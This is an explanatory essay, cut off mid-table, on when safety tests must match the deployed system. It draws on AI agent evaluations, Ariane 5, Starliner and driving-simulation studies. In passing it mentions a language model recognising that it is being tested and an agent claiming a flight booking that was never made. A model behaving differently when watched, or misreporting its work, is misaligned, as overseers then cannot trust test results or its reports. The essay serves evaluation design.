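# When a Safety Test Must Use the Same Architecture as the Deployed System

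## What a test harness leaves out and when that matters

A test harness is the equipment and software that surrounds a system during a test. It supplies the system's inputs, carries out or records its outputs, keeps time and stores the results. Engineers use harnesses because testing the finished product in its real setting may cost too much, take too long or endanger people. But the system then runs in partly artificial surroundings. Spaceflight engineers, developers of self-driving cars and companies that build AI models must all work out how much of the real arrangement a harness can leave out or imitate before a passed test stops being evidence of safety.

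The *system under test* is whatever the test examines. The *deployed system* is the complete system as people use it, including the hardware, software, prompts, tools and services around its main component. Its *architecture* is its components, how they connect, and the order and timing in which they run.

On the road, the computer that controls a car's brakes receives signals from the pedal and the wheels and sends commands to the brakes. In a laboratory test, cables connect the same computer to a simulator that calculates how fast the wheels would be turning and sends matching electrical signals. The brake computer is the system under test, the car is the deployed system, and the simulator, cables and recording equipment make up the harness. This setup leaves out road vibration, worn connectors and the brakes themselves.

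A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs. Testers usually put one in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes do no damage. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of such tests, each task is a folder with an instruction, a container (a self-contained software environment) and a script that checks the result, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. A company's agent works in a setting that includes more, such as a live code repository, passwords, outside services and colleagues who edit the same files.

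The word "harness" has two uses in AI work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tests, from the agent harness, or scaffold. The scaffold is the software that turns a language model into an agent by giving it prompts, tools, memory and a loop of steps. It is part of the product, so it is clearer to use "harness" only for the testing equipment. Anyone who tests "an agent" tests the model and the scaffold together, and Epoch AI reports results for each pairing because the scaffold can change the score. Other parts matter too. When Anthropic redesigned its agent infrastructure, it separated three parts, any of which can fail while the others keep working: the model with its scaffold, the sandboxes and tools that perform actions, and the session log.

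### Kinds of test

Vehicle engineers name many of their tests after the part that is not simulated. The European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, define several of these tests. In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the driving program runs on an ordinary computer and exchanges data with a simulated world. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the final control hardware runs the final software, and its inputs and outputs connect to a simulation, as with the brake computer on its bench. A *vehicle-in-the-loop* test combines a real vehicle, on a test bed or a track, with a virtual environment.

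Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a vehicle-in-the-loop test in which a small model car drives on a real floor using simulated camera images. The driving program turns each image into steering and throttle commands. As the car moves, motion-capture cameras locate it, and the simulator draws the next image from the new position. In their *mixed-reality* test, the car's own sensors supply the view, and the simulator adds only chosen objects, such as an obstacle. For the depth sensor, the software compares the real and simulated distances at each pixel and keeps the nearer one, so that a virtual box in front of a wall hides the wall.

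The mode names don't reflect everything that the testers replaced. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving program on a workstation in every mode, including the one they call real-world, so that delays would be comparable. That is sensible for comparing the modes, but it means that none of the runs could show whether a computer small enough to fit in the car would run the program fast enough.

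Tests also differ in whether the system's outputs affect its later inputs. In an *open-loop* test, a driving program receives recorded traffic, which stays the same whatever the program outputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the simulated world responds to those outputs. Suppose a program steers two centimetres too far to the left at every frame. With a recording, each new frame shows the road from the original driver's position, so the error never builds up. In a closed loop, each new frame shows the road from the car's new position, and after fifty frames the car is a metre off its line unless the program corrects itself.

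A tester who gives a language model one prompt and grades one answer is running an open-loop test. Agents call tools over many turns, change their surroundings and adapt to the results. Anthropic's guide warns that their mistakes can therefore compound, which a grader who looks only at isolated answers will not see.

### Five kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a test harness matches the conditions of use. A harness can match some conditions well and others poorly, so it helps to consider each one separately.

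| Kind | How closely the harness matches the deployed system in... | A mismatch for the brake computer | A mismatch for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface fidelity | commands, tools, message formats and connections | The bench bypasses the car's data network | The sandbox offers a tool that the product lacks |
| Observation fidelity | the inputs that sensors or input software would deliver | The wheel signal has no electrical noise | Short, tidy requests replace users' rambling ones |
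| Timing fidelity | delays, clocks, task length and the order of events | Signals arrive with no lag | Tools answer instantly and sessions end early |
| State fidelity | the surrounding world that the system meets and changes, such as files, traffic or earlier tool results | The simulated road is always dry | Every task starts from a clean folder |
| Configuration fidelity | versions, settings, prompts and serving software | The bench runs last month's software | The test uses a different prompt or memory limit |

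It is hard to predict which mismatches will matter. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied the container's computing resources, which most people would consider a minor operational detail. Engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's stated limits to no limit, and kept the model, the tasks and the rest of the harness the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

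Raising resources to as much as about three times the stated amount mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway, and scores stayed within the noise. Beyond that point, agents began to succeed with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The size of the effect depends on the task: on SWE-bench, a set of less demanding programming tasks, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

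### Likeness and validity

A safety test is *valid* if its result supports the claim that someone wants to make from it, so a harness that resembles the deployed system more closely is not automatically better. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) calls a simulation valid if it is accurate enough for its intended use over a stated range of conditions. Developers who want it to answer several questions have to establish its validity for each one. Sargent advises them to set the acceptable error early, preferably before they start building, and then to build the simplest model that stays within it. Good results in many sets of conditions do not guarantee good results in the rest, and too large an error in any one set makes the model invalid.

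*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the tasks were repaired, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The defective version was therefore fairly good evidence of which agent was better, but poor evidence of how often an agent would succeed. A safety claim usually needs an estimate of how often the system succeeds, because failing less often than a rival is little evidence of whether a system is safe enough to use.

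*Fidelity, Verifiability, and Validity of Simulation* (Feinstein and Cannon, 2001) reviews decades of studies in which higher-fidelity simulation did not produce better training, and cites one finding that it can overstimulate beginners. In medical education, *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues, 2014) also cites several studies in which fidelity appeared unrelated to educational effectiveness. These results concern learning, so they do not justify using a crude harness in a safety test. Pausing a flight simulator to explain a mistake helps the pupil learn, but it would spoil a measurement of how fast the pupil reacts. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) accordingly describes validation as collecting evidence on whether the interpretations, uses and decisions based on a result are appropriate.

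Vehicle regulators have written a similar view into law. The European Union's rules list accuracy and fitness for purpose as separate properties of a simulation, and define validation "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool". A manufacturer must justify the gap it tolerates between simulated and real results, given the test's purpose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but left these provisions unchanged. UN News (2026) reported that new global rules also set strict credibility criteria for virtual testing tools. A proposed amendment to the UN texts, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

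### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

An example shows what can go wrong when a harness lacks validity for the claim. Suppose a company's coding agent does something harmful in 3 of every 1,000 runs. In one of the three, the model makes a bad decision. In the other two, the model's decision is correct, but the tool adapter garbles its request. The adapter is the software that converts the model's requests into commands for the computer. For instance, the model sends a request to delete a folder named "old logs", but the adapter drops the quotation marks, so the computer deletes one folder called "old" and another called "logs".

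The company tests the agent with a stub adapter, a stand-in that records each request and reports success without deleting anything. The test catches the model's bad decisions but misses the real adapter's errors, such as deleting the wrong thing. The measured failure rate is about 1 in 1,000.

A worried manager might order more runs. This is what the company would get if the failures came in exactly at the expected rate:

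| Runs with the stub | Failures | 95% confidence interval, failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The true rate for the deployed agent is 3. Only the smallest test has an interval wide enough to include it. More runs make the company more confident in an estimate that is a third of the true rate.

With *n* runs, the expected squared error of the company's estimate is roughly 0.002² + 0.001/*n*, the square of the constant error plus the variance due to chance. The two terms are equal at about 250 runs. Beyond that, the missing adapter contributes more error than chance does, and its contribution stays the same as *n* grows. Anthropic's engineers make a similar point about benchmark scores, where the effects of infrastructure add to the usual confidence interval, which already spans 1 to 2 percentage points.

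Reading the test records more closely would not make the result reliable. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript (the complete record of a run) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. With a stub adapter, the company has no real outcome to inspect, and the transcript of a run that would have destroyed two folders looks normal.

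The stub also skews choices about what to fix. If engineers halve the model's bad decisions, the failure rate falls by half in the harness but only from 3 to 2.5 per 1,000, or about 17 percent, in deployment.

The company can sometimes test the adapter separately and add the two rates. The sum is right if the testers give the adapter the same kinds of requests that the model sends, and if neither part changes how the other behaves. But a model that receives an error message from the adapter may retry harmlessly or try something more drastic, and the testers can find out which only by testing the two parts together.

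### When a harness may leave a component out

No harness can copy everything, and for many claims it does not have to. A workable rule is that a harness may omit or replace a component if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The component cannot affect the property that the testers claim to have established.
2. The replacement can only make failure more likely.
3. The testers have measured the difference that the replacement makes.

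If none of these conditions holds, the harness must share the component with the deployed system. The stub adapter meets none of them, because the real adapter affects how often the agent does harm, the stub makes harm less likely, and nobody compared the two. The rule still needs to be checked against evidence from real failures in spacecraft, cars and AI agents.

It is hard to prove that something left out of a test is irrelevant, though easy to claim it. The European Union's rules define "abstraction" as keeping the essential aspects of a system and ignoring the rest. According to the rules, every abstraction relies on the assumption that the omissions do not significantly affect the intended use. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, adds that engineers need to confirm this, typically by comparing the model's results with real-world experiments. The European rules also require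 sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary a simulation's inputs and parameters to see which ones affect the result. Whether an omission matters depends on the claim the test is meant to support. A car's paint does not affect its own brake computer, but it may well affect the camera of the car behind. If a language model can recognise that it is being tested, even a folder's name might affect its behaviour.

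A deliberately harsh replacement makes a test conservative only for some claims. Suppose the bench sends the brake computer a noisier signal than any real sensor would produce. If extra noise can only increase failures, the failure rate on the bench is an upper limit for the same situations on the road, though not an estimate of the rate there. Testers have to work out what counts as harsh for each claim, however. Tight memory limits lower an agent's success rate, so a test with those limits is conservative if the claim is that the agent can finish its work. The same test could miss a dangerous ability if the claim is that the agent *cannot* carry out a cyberattack, because an attacker may run it on a machine with more memory.

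Measurement is the most widely usable of the three conditions, but it takes the most work. Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers set a guaranteed allocation of resources and a higher ceiling at which the system kills the container. They then adjust the gap until scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed this method for time, processing power and memory, and now gives agents eight hours per task, a limit that frontier models rarely or never reach. That works for comparing models, but a company whose own agent gets ten minutes and a small container still needs to know how the agent behaves under those limits.

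The European rules require manufacturers to add safety margins that reflect any remaining uncertainty. Testers can also run the same scenario once in the harness and once in the real system, then use the differences to correct the harness's estimate statistically.

The measurement has to be precise enough to support the claim, though. In Anthropic's experiment, scores across the moderate resource settings varied by just under 2 percentage points, which is tolerable for a leaderboard. A comparison with that much variation would probably have missed the 2 failures in 1,000 runs that the stub adapter hid, a difference of 0.2 points.

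## Ariane 5 and Starliner: flight hardware replaced by simulated units

The stub adapter was an invented example, but in 1996 a similar stand-in helped to hide a fault that destroyed Europe's Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at a height of roughly 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The aviation journalist Tim Furniss reported that it was carrying four Cluster science satellites worth more than $500 million. The heads of the European and French space agencies appointed an independent inquiry board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), describes what went wrong and which tests could have caught it.

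### The overflow

Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system (SRI, from its French initials), a box of laser gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The SRI calculated the rocket's orientation and movement and sent them to the main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to hold the course. The rocket carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup.

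The SRI's design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. Its software included a routine that aligns the instruments before launch, while the rocket stands still, by finding north and the direction of gravity. The result is meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 the routine kept running for a while so that the launch team could restart a countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This feature had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparations followed a different sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. On Ariane 5, the routine ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

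The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the ignition command, the software tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The value did not fit, and the conversion produced an error. The rest took a little over two seconds:

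1. The backup SRI shut down, because its specification required the processor to stop after any software error of this kind.
2. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active SRI reached the same error and shut down too.
3. The active SRI sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as if it were flight data.
4. The main computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.
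5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air loads tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

The alignment routine would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

Engineers had looked for this type of error and identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and had concluded that physical limits or wide margins made an overflow impossible. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked this conclusion against trajectory data. The backup could not help because its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely strike two computers at once, and not for a design error, which affects both.

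### The simulated guidance unit

Ariane 5's engineers tested the flight control system in stages, from single items of equipment up to the whole system. Each stage was supposed to check what the previous one could not. At the equipment stage, the SRI went through rigorous environmental tests, some harsher than anything expected on Ariane 5. But nobody ran it through the new rocket's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

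At the system stage, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, covering normal trajectories, degraded trajectories and equipment failures. The test bench included much of the real flight equipment, but specially written software modules replaced the SRIs and supplied their output. Engineers used a real SRI only in some open-loop tests, which apparently checked little more than its wiring and its communication with the main computer.

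No test combined the SRI's own software with Ariane 5's trajectory. The equipment tests used the real unit but did not include the trajectory, and the system simulations that did include it replaced the SRI with a module that produced the output of a working one. Because that module did not run the routine that failed, more simulated flights would not have revealed the fault.

The project had originally planned to do better. A test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration in three dimensions, so testers who want a real SRI in the loop have to feed it some artificial signals. They can mount the unit on a turntable that really moves the gyroscopes, and inject simulated accelerometer signals through a test connector. That method is accurate but expensive. Or they can inject both sets of signals, which is cheaper and depends on how good the simulated signals are. Either way, the SRI's complete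 software runs, along with much of its electronics. The project chose the cheaper method, then abandoned it in 1992 for four reasons:

- The SRI should count as fully qualified by its own equipment tests.
- Navigation depends on very precise measurements, and the electronics that generated the test signals could not match that precision.
- Engineers can simulate a failing SRI only with a model, since they cannot make real equipment fail in a chosen way.
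- The SRI works in steps of one millisecond and the simulation worked in steps of six, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

Lions and colleagues accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision carried a definite risk. The two arguments about precision concern how accurately the rocket steers, which engineers can establish separately by analysis and computer simulation. A system test also has to show that the parts work together, so the board considered it clearly better to give up some accuracy and include the real unit. The need to simulate failures is a good reason to keep a model for those runs, but engineers can still run the normal flight with real equipment. The remaining argument, that the SRI was already qualified, was wrong for Ariane 5.

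The board allowed a simulator to replace real equipment if a careful check showed that earlier tests had covered everything the simulator would leave out. Nobody made that check properly for the SRI, and the SRI met none of the three conditions for leaving a component out of a harness. The Cluster project's manager told Furniss that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment.

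The board concluded that the fault "would have been exposed" if the supplier, or the project when accepting the unit, had put one SRI on a turntable and injected the acceleration signals predicted for an Ariane 5 flight. It was slightly more cautious about a full system simulation with a real SRI, which it said "could have" revealed the fault. After the accident, investigators reproduced the same chain of events with even less equipment, by running the SRI's software on a computer with a simulated environment and the trajectory recorded in flight. The flight had been normal until the SRIs failed, so a test with the real code and the predicted trajectory would presumably have exposed the fault without real gyroscopes.

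The board recommended a test facility that would use realistic input data and as much real equipment as technically feasible, and would run complete closed-loop simulations before every mission. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Furniss reported that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million in total and would delay the next flight well into 1997.

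### Starliner's clock

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing developed for NASA to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew to orbit, without a crew, on 20 December 2019, on an Atlas V rocket from United Launch Alliance (ULA). As planned, the rocket released it a little short of orbit. Starliner was supposed to fire its own engines 31 minutes into the flight to reach orbit (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*).

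The capsule timed its manoeuvres after separation with a mission clock, which it set by reading the time from the rocket. The rocket sets the correct launch time only in the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. NASA explained that a coding error made Starliner read the time before the terminal count began, which left its clock about 11 hours wrong, according to SpaceNews. When the engines were due to fire, the clock showed a time many hours past the scheduled burn, so the software skipped it. Trouble with the radio link then delayed commands from the ground. Controllers eventually got the capsule into a stable orbit, but it had too little fuel left to reach the station and landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

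For a joint launch simulation with ULA, Boeing had sent real avionics boxes loaded with Starliner's flight software to ULA's plant in Denver, Aerospace America reported. But the simulation ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the first manoeuvre that depended on the mission clock, so the error did not show. John Mulholland, the manager of Boeing's Starliner programme, admitted that running the simulation "for a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*.

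His remark implies that the clock was already wrong when the test stopped. If so, engineers could have found the error without running the test longer, by comparing the capsule's clock with the simulated launch time. Mulholland said the team had not recognised how sensitive the mission was to the clock, which may explain why nobody made the comparison. With a longer run, testers don't need to know in advance that the clock matters, because a missed engine burn is hard to overlook.

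Boeing tested the rest of the mission in segments too. A single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and the team thought it more logical to test each segment thoroughly. But every segment needs a starting state, which testers have to supply. Suppose they begin a segment just before the engine burn and set the mission clock to 30 minutes. The burn happens on time and the test passes, because the testers supplied the value that the launch segment should have produced. Both segments can pass this way, and the mission will still fail if the clock is wrong after the real launch.

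Besides running long enough, the simulation had to reproduce the hours before the terminal count, when the rocket's clock did not yet hold the correct time. If the simulated rocket had supplied the correct launch time from the beginning, Starliner's clock would have been right however early its software read the launch time.

### The missing thruster map

While Starliner was in orbit, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of its software for similar mistakes and found one in the code that prepares for landing. Starliner consists of a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which provides propulsion and burns up in the atmosphere. Shortly before re-entry the two separate, and the service module fires its thrusters to move clear. Its propulsion controller uses a "jet map", a record of the thrusters and valves the software operates. The controller uses one map while the modules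 are joined and another after they separate.

The controller's design came from another programme. SpaceNews reported that its interface documents mentioned only the map for the joined spacecraft, and the software lacked the map for the service module after separation. With the wrong map, the service module could have hit the crew module and damaged its heat shield. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, saw "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure", as quoted in Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*.

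Boeing had tested this part of the software before the flight, but with an emulator, a stand-in that imitates a component's behaviour at its interface. The real propulsion controller was in New Mexico, where engineers were using it to test-fire the service module's thrusters. Mulholland said that the emulator did not have the right jet map. The test therefore could not reveal that the flight software lacked it too.

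If separate teams write the flight software and the emulator from the same interface document, a requirement missing from the document will be missing from both. The software and the emulator will then work together despite the omission. Simulated tools for AI agents can reproduce their makers' misunderstandings in the same way.

The controller was back in the laboratory before the two-day flight ended, and possibly before it began. Engineers connected it and ran the separation sequence again, completing the test that Boeing had not managed to run before launch. They identified the mapping error and sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before landing.

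A complete run from launch to landing with the faulty emulator would have revealed only the wrong clock, and a short test of the separation sequence with the real controller would have revealed only the error in the thruster map. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), which includes the investigators' first findings, states that action from the ground prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases and that testing failed to find the errors "despite their detectability".

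### NASA's corrective actions

By March 2020 a joint NASA and Boeing review team had listed 61 corrective actions for the two software errors. One was to improve end-to-end testing, with emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". This standard sensibly judges an emulator by its purpose, but it leaves engineers to decide how similar the emulator needs to be. NASA also agreed to review the test environments and audit the scripts Boeing used in testing.

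By July the list had grown to 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. These called for more tests of hardware and software together and for Boeing to address any gaps in its simulations and emulators, according to ClickOrlando (2020). Before each flight, Boeing would also have to do an end-to-end "run for record" with as much flight hardware as it could get. *NASA completes investigation on flawed Boeing Starliner capsule test flight* notes that NASA and Boeing did not release the complete list. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how strictly they defined a gap. *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (AIAA, 2021) reports that NASA and Boeing announced in June 2021 that they had closed every action.

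In a further change that bears directly on the thruster map, Boeing now requires test planners to specify which hardware must be in the laboratory as well as which tests to run. If a particular avionics box matters, the qualification test cannot run until that box is available.

The investigation also criticised NASA's supervision. Steve Stich, who managed the agency's commercial crew programme, said insufficient oversight had let the software problems through. Burghardt reported that NASA may have given more attention to SpaceX, the other company building a crew capsule, because SpaceX developed software in a less traditional way and NASA was more comfortable with Boeing's methods.

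Full mission rehearsals began during preparations for Starliner's second uncrewed flight, in 2022. Before the first flight with astronauts, the rehearsal lasted several days at Boeing's avionics laboratory in Houston. Three astronauts worked in a simulated flight deck connected to the spacecraft's avionics and to the control rooms at NASA's Johnson Space Center. According to NASA, they used the flight software and rehearsed the whole mission, from before launch to landing. Such a rehearsal includes every transition between mission phases, so it addresses the weakness that had hidden the clock error.

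A software rehearsal still depends on simulated sensor data, which limits what it can reveal. When Starliner carried its first crew in June 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. The team recovered four of them and completed the docking, but NASA later brought the capsule home without its crew. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, summarises NASA's finding that the thrusters had operated outside the conditions for which they were qualified. A software rehearsal contains no hot thrusters, so repeating it would not have exposed the problem. NASA traced the 2019 radio trouble to interference, and all but one of the 37 interruptions occurred over northern Europe and Russia. A laboratory test would also have missed that problem unless someone had thought to simulate the interference.

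NASA did have a warning about the thrusters, though. Tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that temperatures could exceed the qualification limits, and thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the question. Boeing has since modified the service module to control the heat, and NASA intends to test the changes on another uncrewed flight, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). The launch is scheduled for January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026).

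### "Test as you fly"

Spacecraft engineers have a rule for avoiding such failures, called "test as you fly" or "test like you fly". Under this rule, they should test the flight hardware, software and procedures in the same order and conditions as in the real mission. Nobody can follow it fully on the ground, where the spacecraft is not weightless or moving at orbital speed. Much of the work is therefore listing the exceptions and justifying each one.

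The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government on space programmes, has done much to formalise the rule. Its *Test Like You Fly* (2010) grew out of a 2008 workshop of government and industry engineers, and it later published a guide covering space, launch and ground systems. White's *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing* (2008) shows how engineers can assess a mission phase by phase. A table marks whether they can, should or cannot reproduce each aspect of a phase, including its environment, configuration, timeline and initial conditions. In the example, testers cannot reproduce the configuration during ascent or the environment while the spacecraft finds the Sun, but they can reproduce the timeline and initial conditions in both phases. Boeing lost those two aspects when it divided Starliner's mission into segments.

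In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues propose a more detailed procedure for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Many Artemis spacecraft will connect with one another for the first time in space, where repairs are difficult. For every planned test, engineers would compare the test setup with the flight and record each difference as an exception. They would judge whether the difference could affect the crew's safety or the mission's success. Programme managers would decide whether to accept the risk or require a better test. A searchable database would hold all the exceptions for the final review before launch.

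The procedure also grades the hardware on each side of a connection:

| Grade | What the testers connect |
|---|---|
| A | Flight hardware to flight hardware |
| B | Flight hardware to a high-fidelity emulator |
| C | A high-fidelity emulator to an off-the-shelf emulator |
| D | One off-the-shelf emulator to another |

The grade measures how much of the real equipment a test used, which is not always what matters. Boeing's joint test with ULA used real avionics boxes and still missed the clock error. Gill and colleagues therefore grade operations separately, including whether the test covers the mission from start to finish and the transitions between phases. The joint test would have scored badly on that scale.

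Under such a procedure, the entry for Starliner's separation test might have recorded that an emulator replaced the propulsion controller, that nobody had compared the emulator's jet maps with the real unit's, and that the substitution could affect crew safety. A manager who read this would have had good reason to ask when the controller would return from New Mexico.

An unlisted exception can go unnoticed for years. Before the space shuttle mission STS-93, technicians had used small pins to plug two damaged oxygen tubes in one of the engines. They treated this as a standard repair that needed no test firing, so managers could not see how often it happened. A pin came out in flight and damaged the engine's nozzle. In ground tests of the engines, 19 pins had come out, 18 of them in the first firing. One test firing after the repair would probably have dislodged a loose pin.

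Even a written justification can be wrong. The Ariane project's most important reason for leaving out the SRI was false, and an exception list would have helped only if someone had asked what "fully qualified" meant and compared the answer with Ariane 5's trajectory. Gill and colleagues stress that approving an exception does not reduce the risk, and they warn of the "normalization of deviance", in which people accept a departure from the rules so often that it comes to seem normal. Starliner's thrusters are a plausible example. Approval also tends to come near the end of a programme, when little money or time remains for a better test, so Gill and colleagues want engineers to start the list during planning.

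Engineers can also start from the possible failures and work back to the tests. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance* requires a like-you-fly test or a suitable analysis for every fault that could end the mission. Any fault that a test has not ruled out goes to the programme's managers as a risk. For Ariane 5, this approach would have led engineers to ask what could make both SRIs shut down at once, a question that is easy to miss when checking a list of equipment.

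### The case for testing in pieces

Mulholland denied that Boeing had taken shortcuts. He said the team had done "an abundance of testing" and that other companies divided their tests in the same way. Dividing tests lets a laboratory repeat a half-hour segment 50 times in the time one 25-hour run takes, with different winds, faults or software versions. When a short test fails, engineers have fewer possible causes to examine and can quickly try again. Problems also tend to cost less to repair before a component is installed in a finished spacecraft.

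Established practice also supports this for physical tests. BAE Systems' *Adapting Space System Test Campaigns for High Risk Posture Missions* (2024) reports that environmental testing is generally considered most revealing at lower levels of assembly. A former US military standard, quoted by Gill and colleagues, advised engineers to verify most requirements at the lowest practicable level, but to verify those that depend on integration, such as connections to other systems, at the highest practical level. Starliner's clock depended on a connection to the rocket, and its thruster map depended on a connection between the main software and the propulsion controller. By that standard, both should have been tested as part of the larger system.

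Emulators are often unavoidable. A spacecraft may already be in orbit before engineers finish the one that will dock with it, and flight hardware is too valuable to expose to every fault testers want to try. Gill and colleagues accept high-fidelity emulators in such cases, and lower-fidelity ones if managers understand the remaining risk.

These arguments justify doing most of the testing in pieces and much of it with emulators, but not all of it. A complete run would have taken Boeing perhaps a day or two of laboratory time, plus preparation. The Ariane project needed a turntable, one SRI and a trajectory it had already calculated. Scarce hardware explains why Boeing's controller was missing on the day of the test, but not why nobody repeated the test when the controller came back.

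Integrated tests can also expose errors in the emulators. Before the launch of the space station's US laboratory module, engineers powered up the whole module and ran it much as the crew would in orbit. Its main computers crashed because their processors could not finish their tasks in time. Earlier tests had missed the problem because the software laboratory simulated the traffic on a data bus inaccurately. Engineers corrected the software before launch. Gill and colleagues also report that many faults in Artemis I appeared only when the real flight and ground systems were combined at the launch site, despite earlier tests in high-fidelity laboratories. They chose these cases to argue for integrated testing and do not count the integrated tests that found no faults. Their examples show that such tests can catch serious faults, but not how often they do so for a given cost.

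Mulholland's best defence was that his critics had the benefit of hindsight. Anyone who knows about a fault can name a test that would have caught it, and engineers cannot run every conceivable test. This defence is weaker for Ariane, whose engineers had recognised the importance of including the real SRI and then changed their minds. It is fairer for Starliner, because the team had not realised how much depended on the clock. But the engineers did not need to foresee either error. They could have made it routine to run the software across every boundary between segments at least once, and to compare every emulator with the real component when both were available.

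When a complete run is impossible, segmented tests can still support a claim about the whole mission, but only if each segment always ends in a state within the range from which tests show the next one works. To check this, engineers have to record the state at the end of each segment and compare it with the starting state assumed for the next. For Starliner, that would have meant comparing two clock readings that differed by 11 hours.

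## One driving system tested in simulation, in mixed reality and in a physical car

To measure how much simulated parts change a test result, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the same driving programs on the same courses in four setups, from pure simulation to a physical model car on a real floor, and compared the failures. Spacecraft engineers can rarely make this kind of comparison because they seldom fly the same mission twice.

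### The car, the programs and the courses

The vehicle was a Donkey Car, an open-source model car that many researchers use. It carried a forward-facing colour camera and a depth sensor with a range of five metres. Two driving programs controlled it, one at a time.

The *end-to-end* program was a single neural network, based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, that turned each camera image directly into driving commands. The team trained it on 50 laps of real driving. In the *modular* program, one module grouped the depth sensor's measurements into clusters and treated them as obstacles, a planner chose a path around them, and a controller steered along that path.

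There were three courses, each with two obstacles:

- On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight stretches of a small track in a robotics laboratory, where the program had plenty of time to react.
- The hard course used the same track, but with one obstacle on a bend and the other just after it.
- The unfamiliar course was in a larger room with a cluttered background, a different floor colour and narrower lane markings. The end-to-end program had never trained there.

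The four setups differed in what they kept real:

| Setup | The car's motion | The sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real run | Real | Real |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so if the results differ, that change is probably the cause. The table has no row for real sensor data with simulated motion. That combination cannot run in a closed loop, because a real camera cannot move with a simulated car.

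### Failures that appeared in one setup and not in another

A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The team did not use the vehicle-in-the-loop setup in the unfamiliar room.

| Program and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
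| End-to-end, unfamiliar | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
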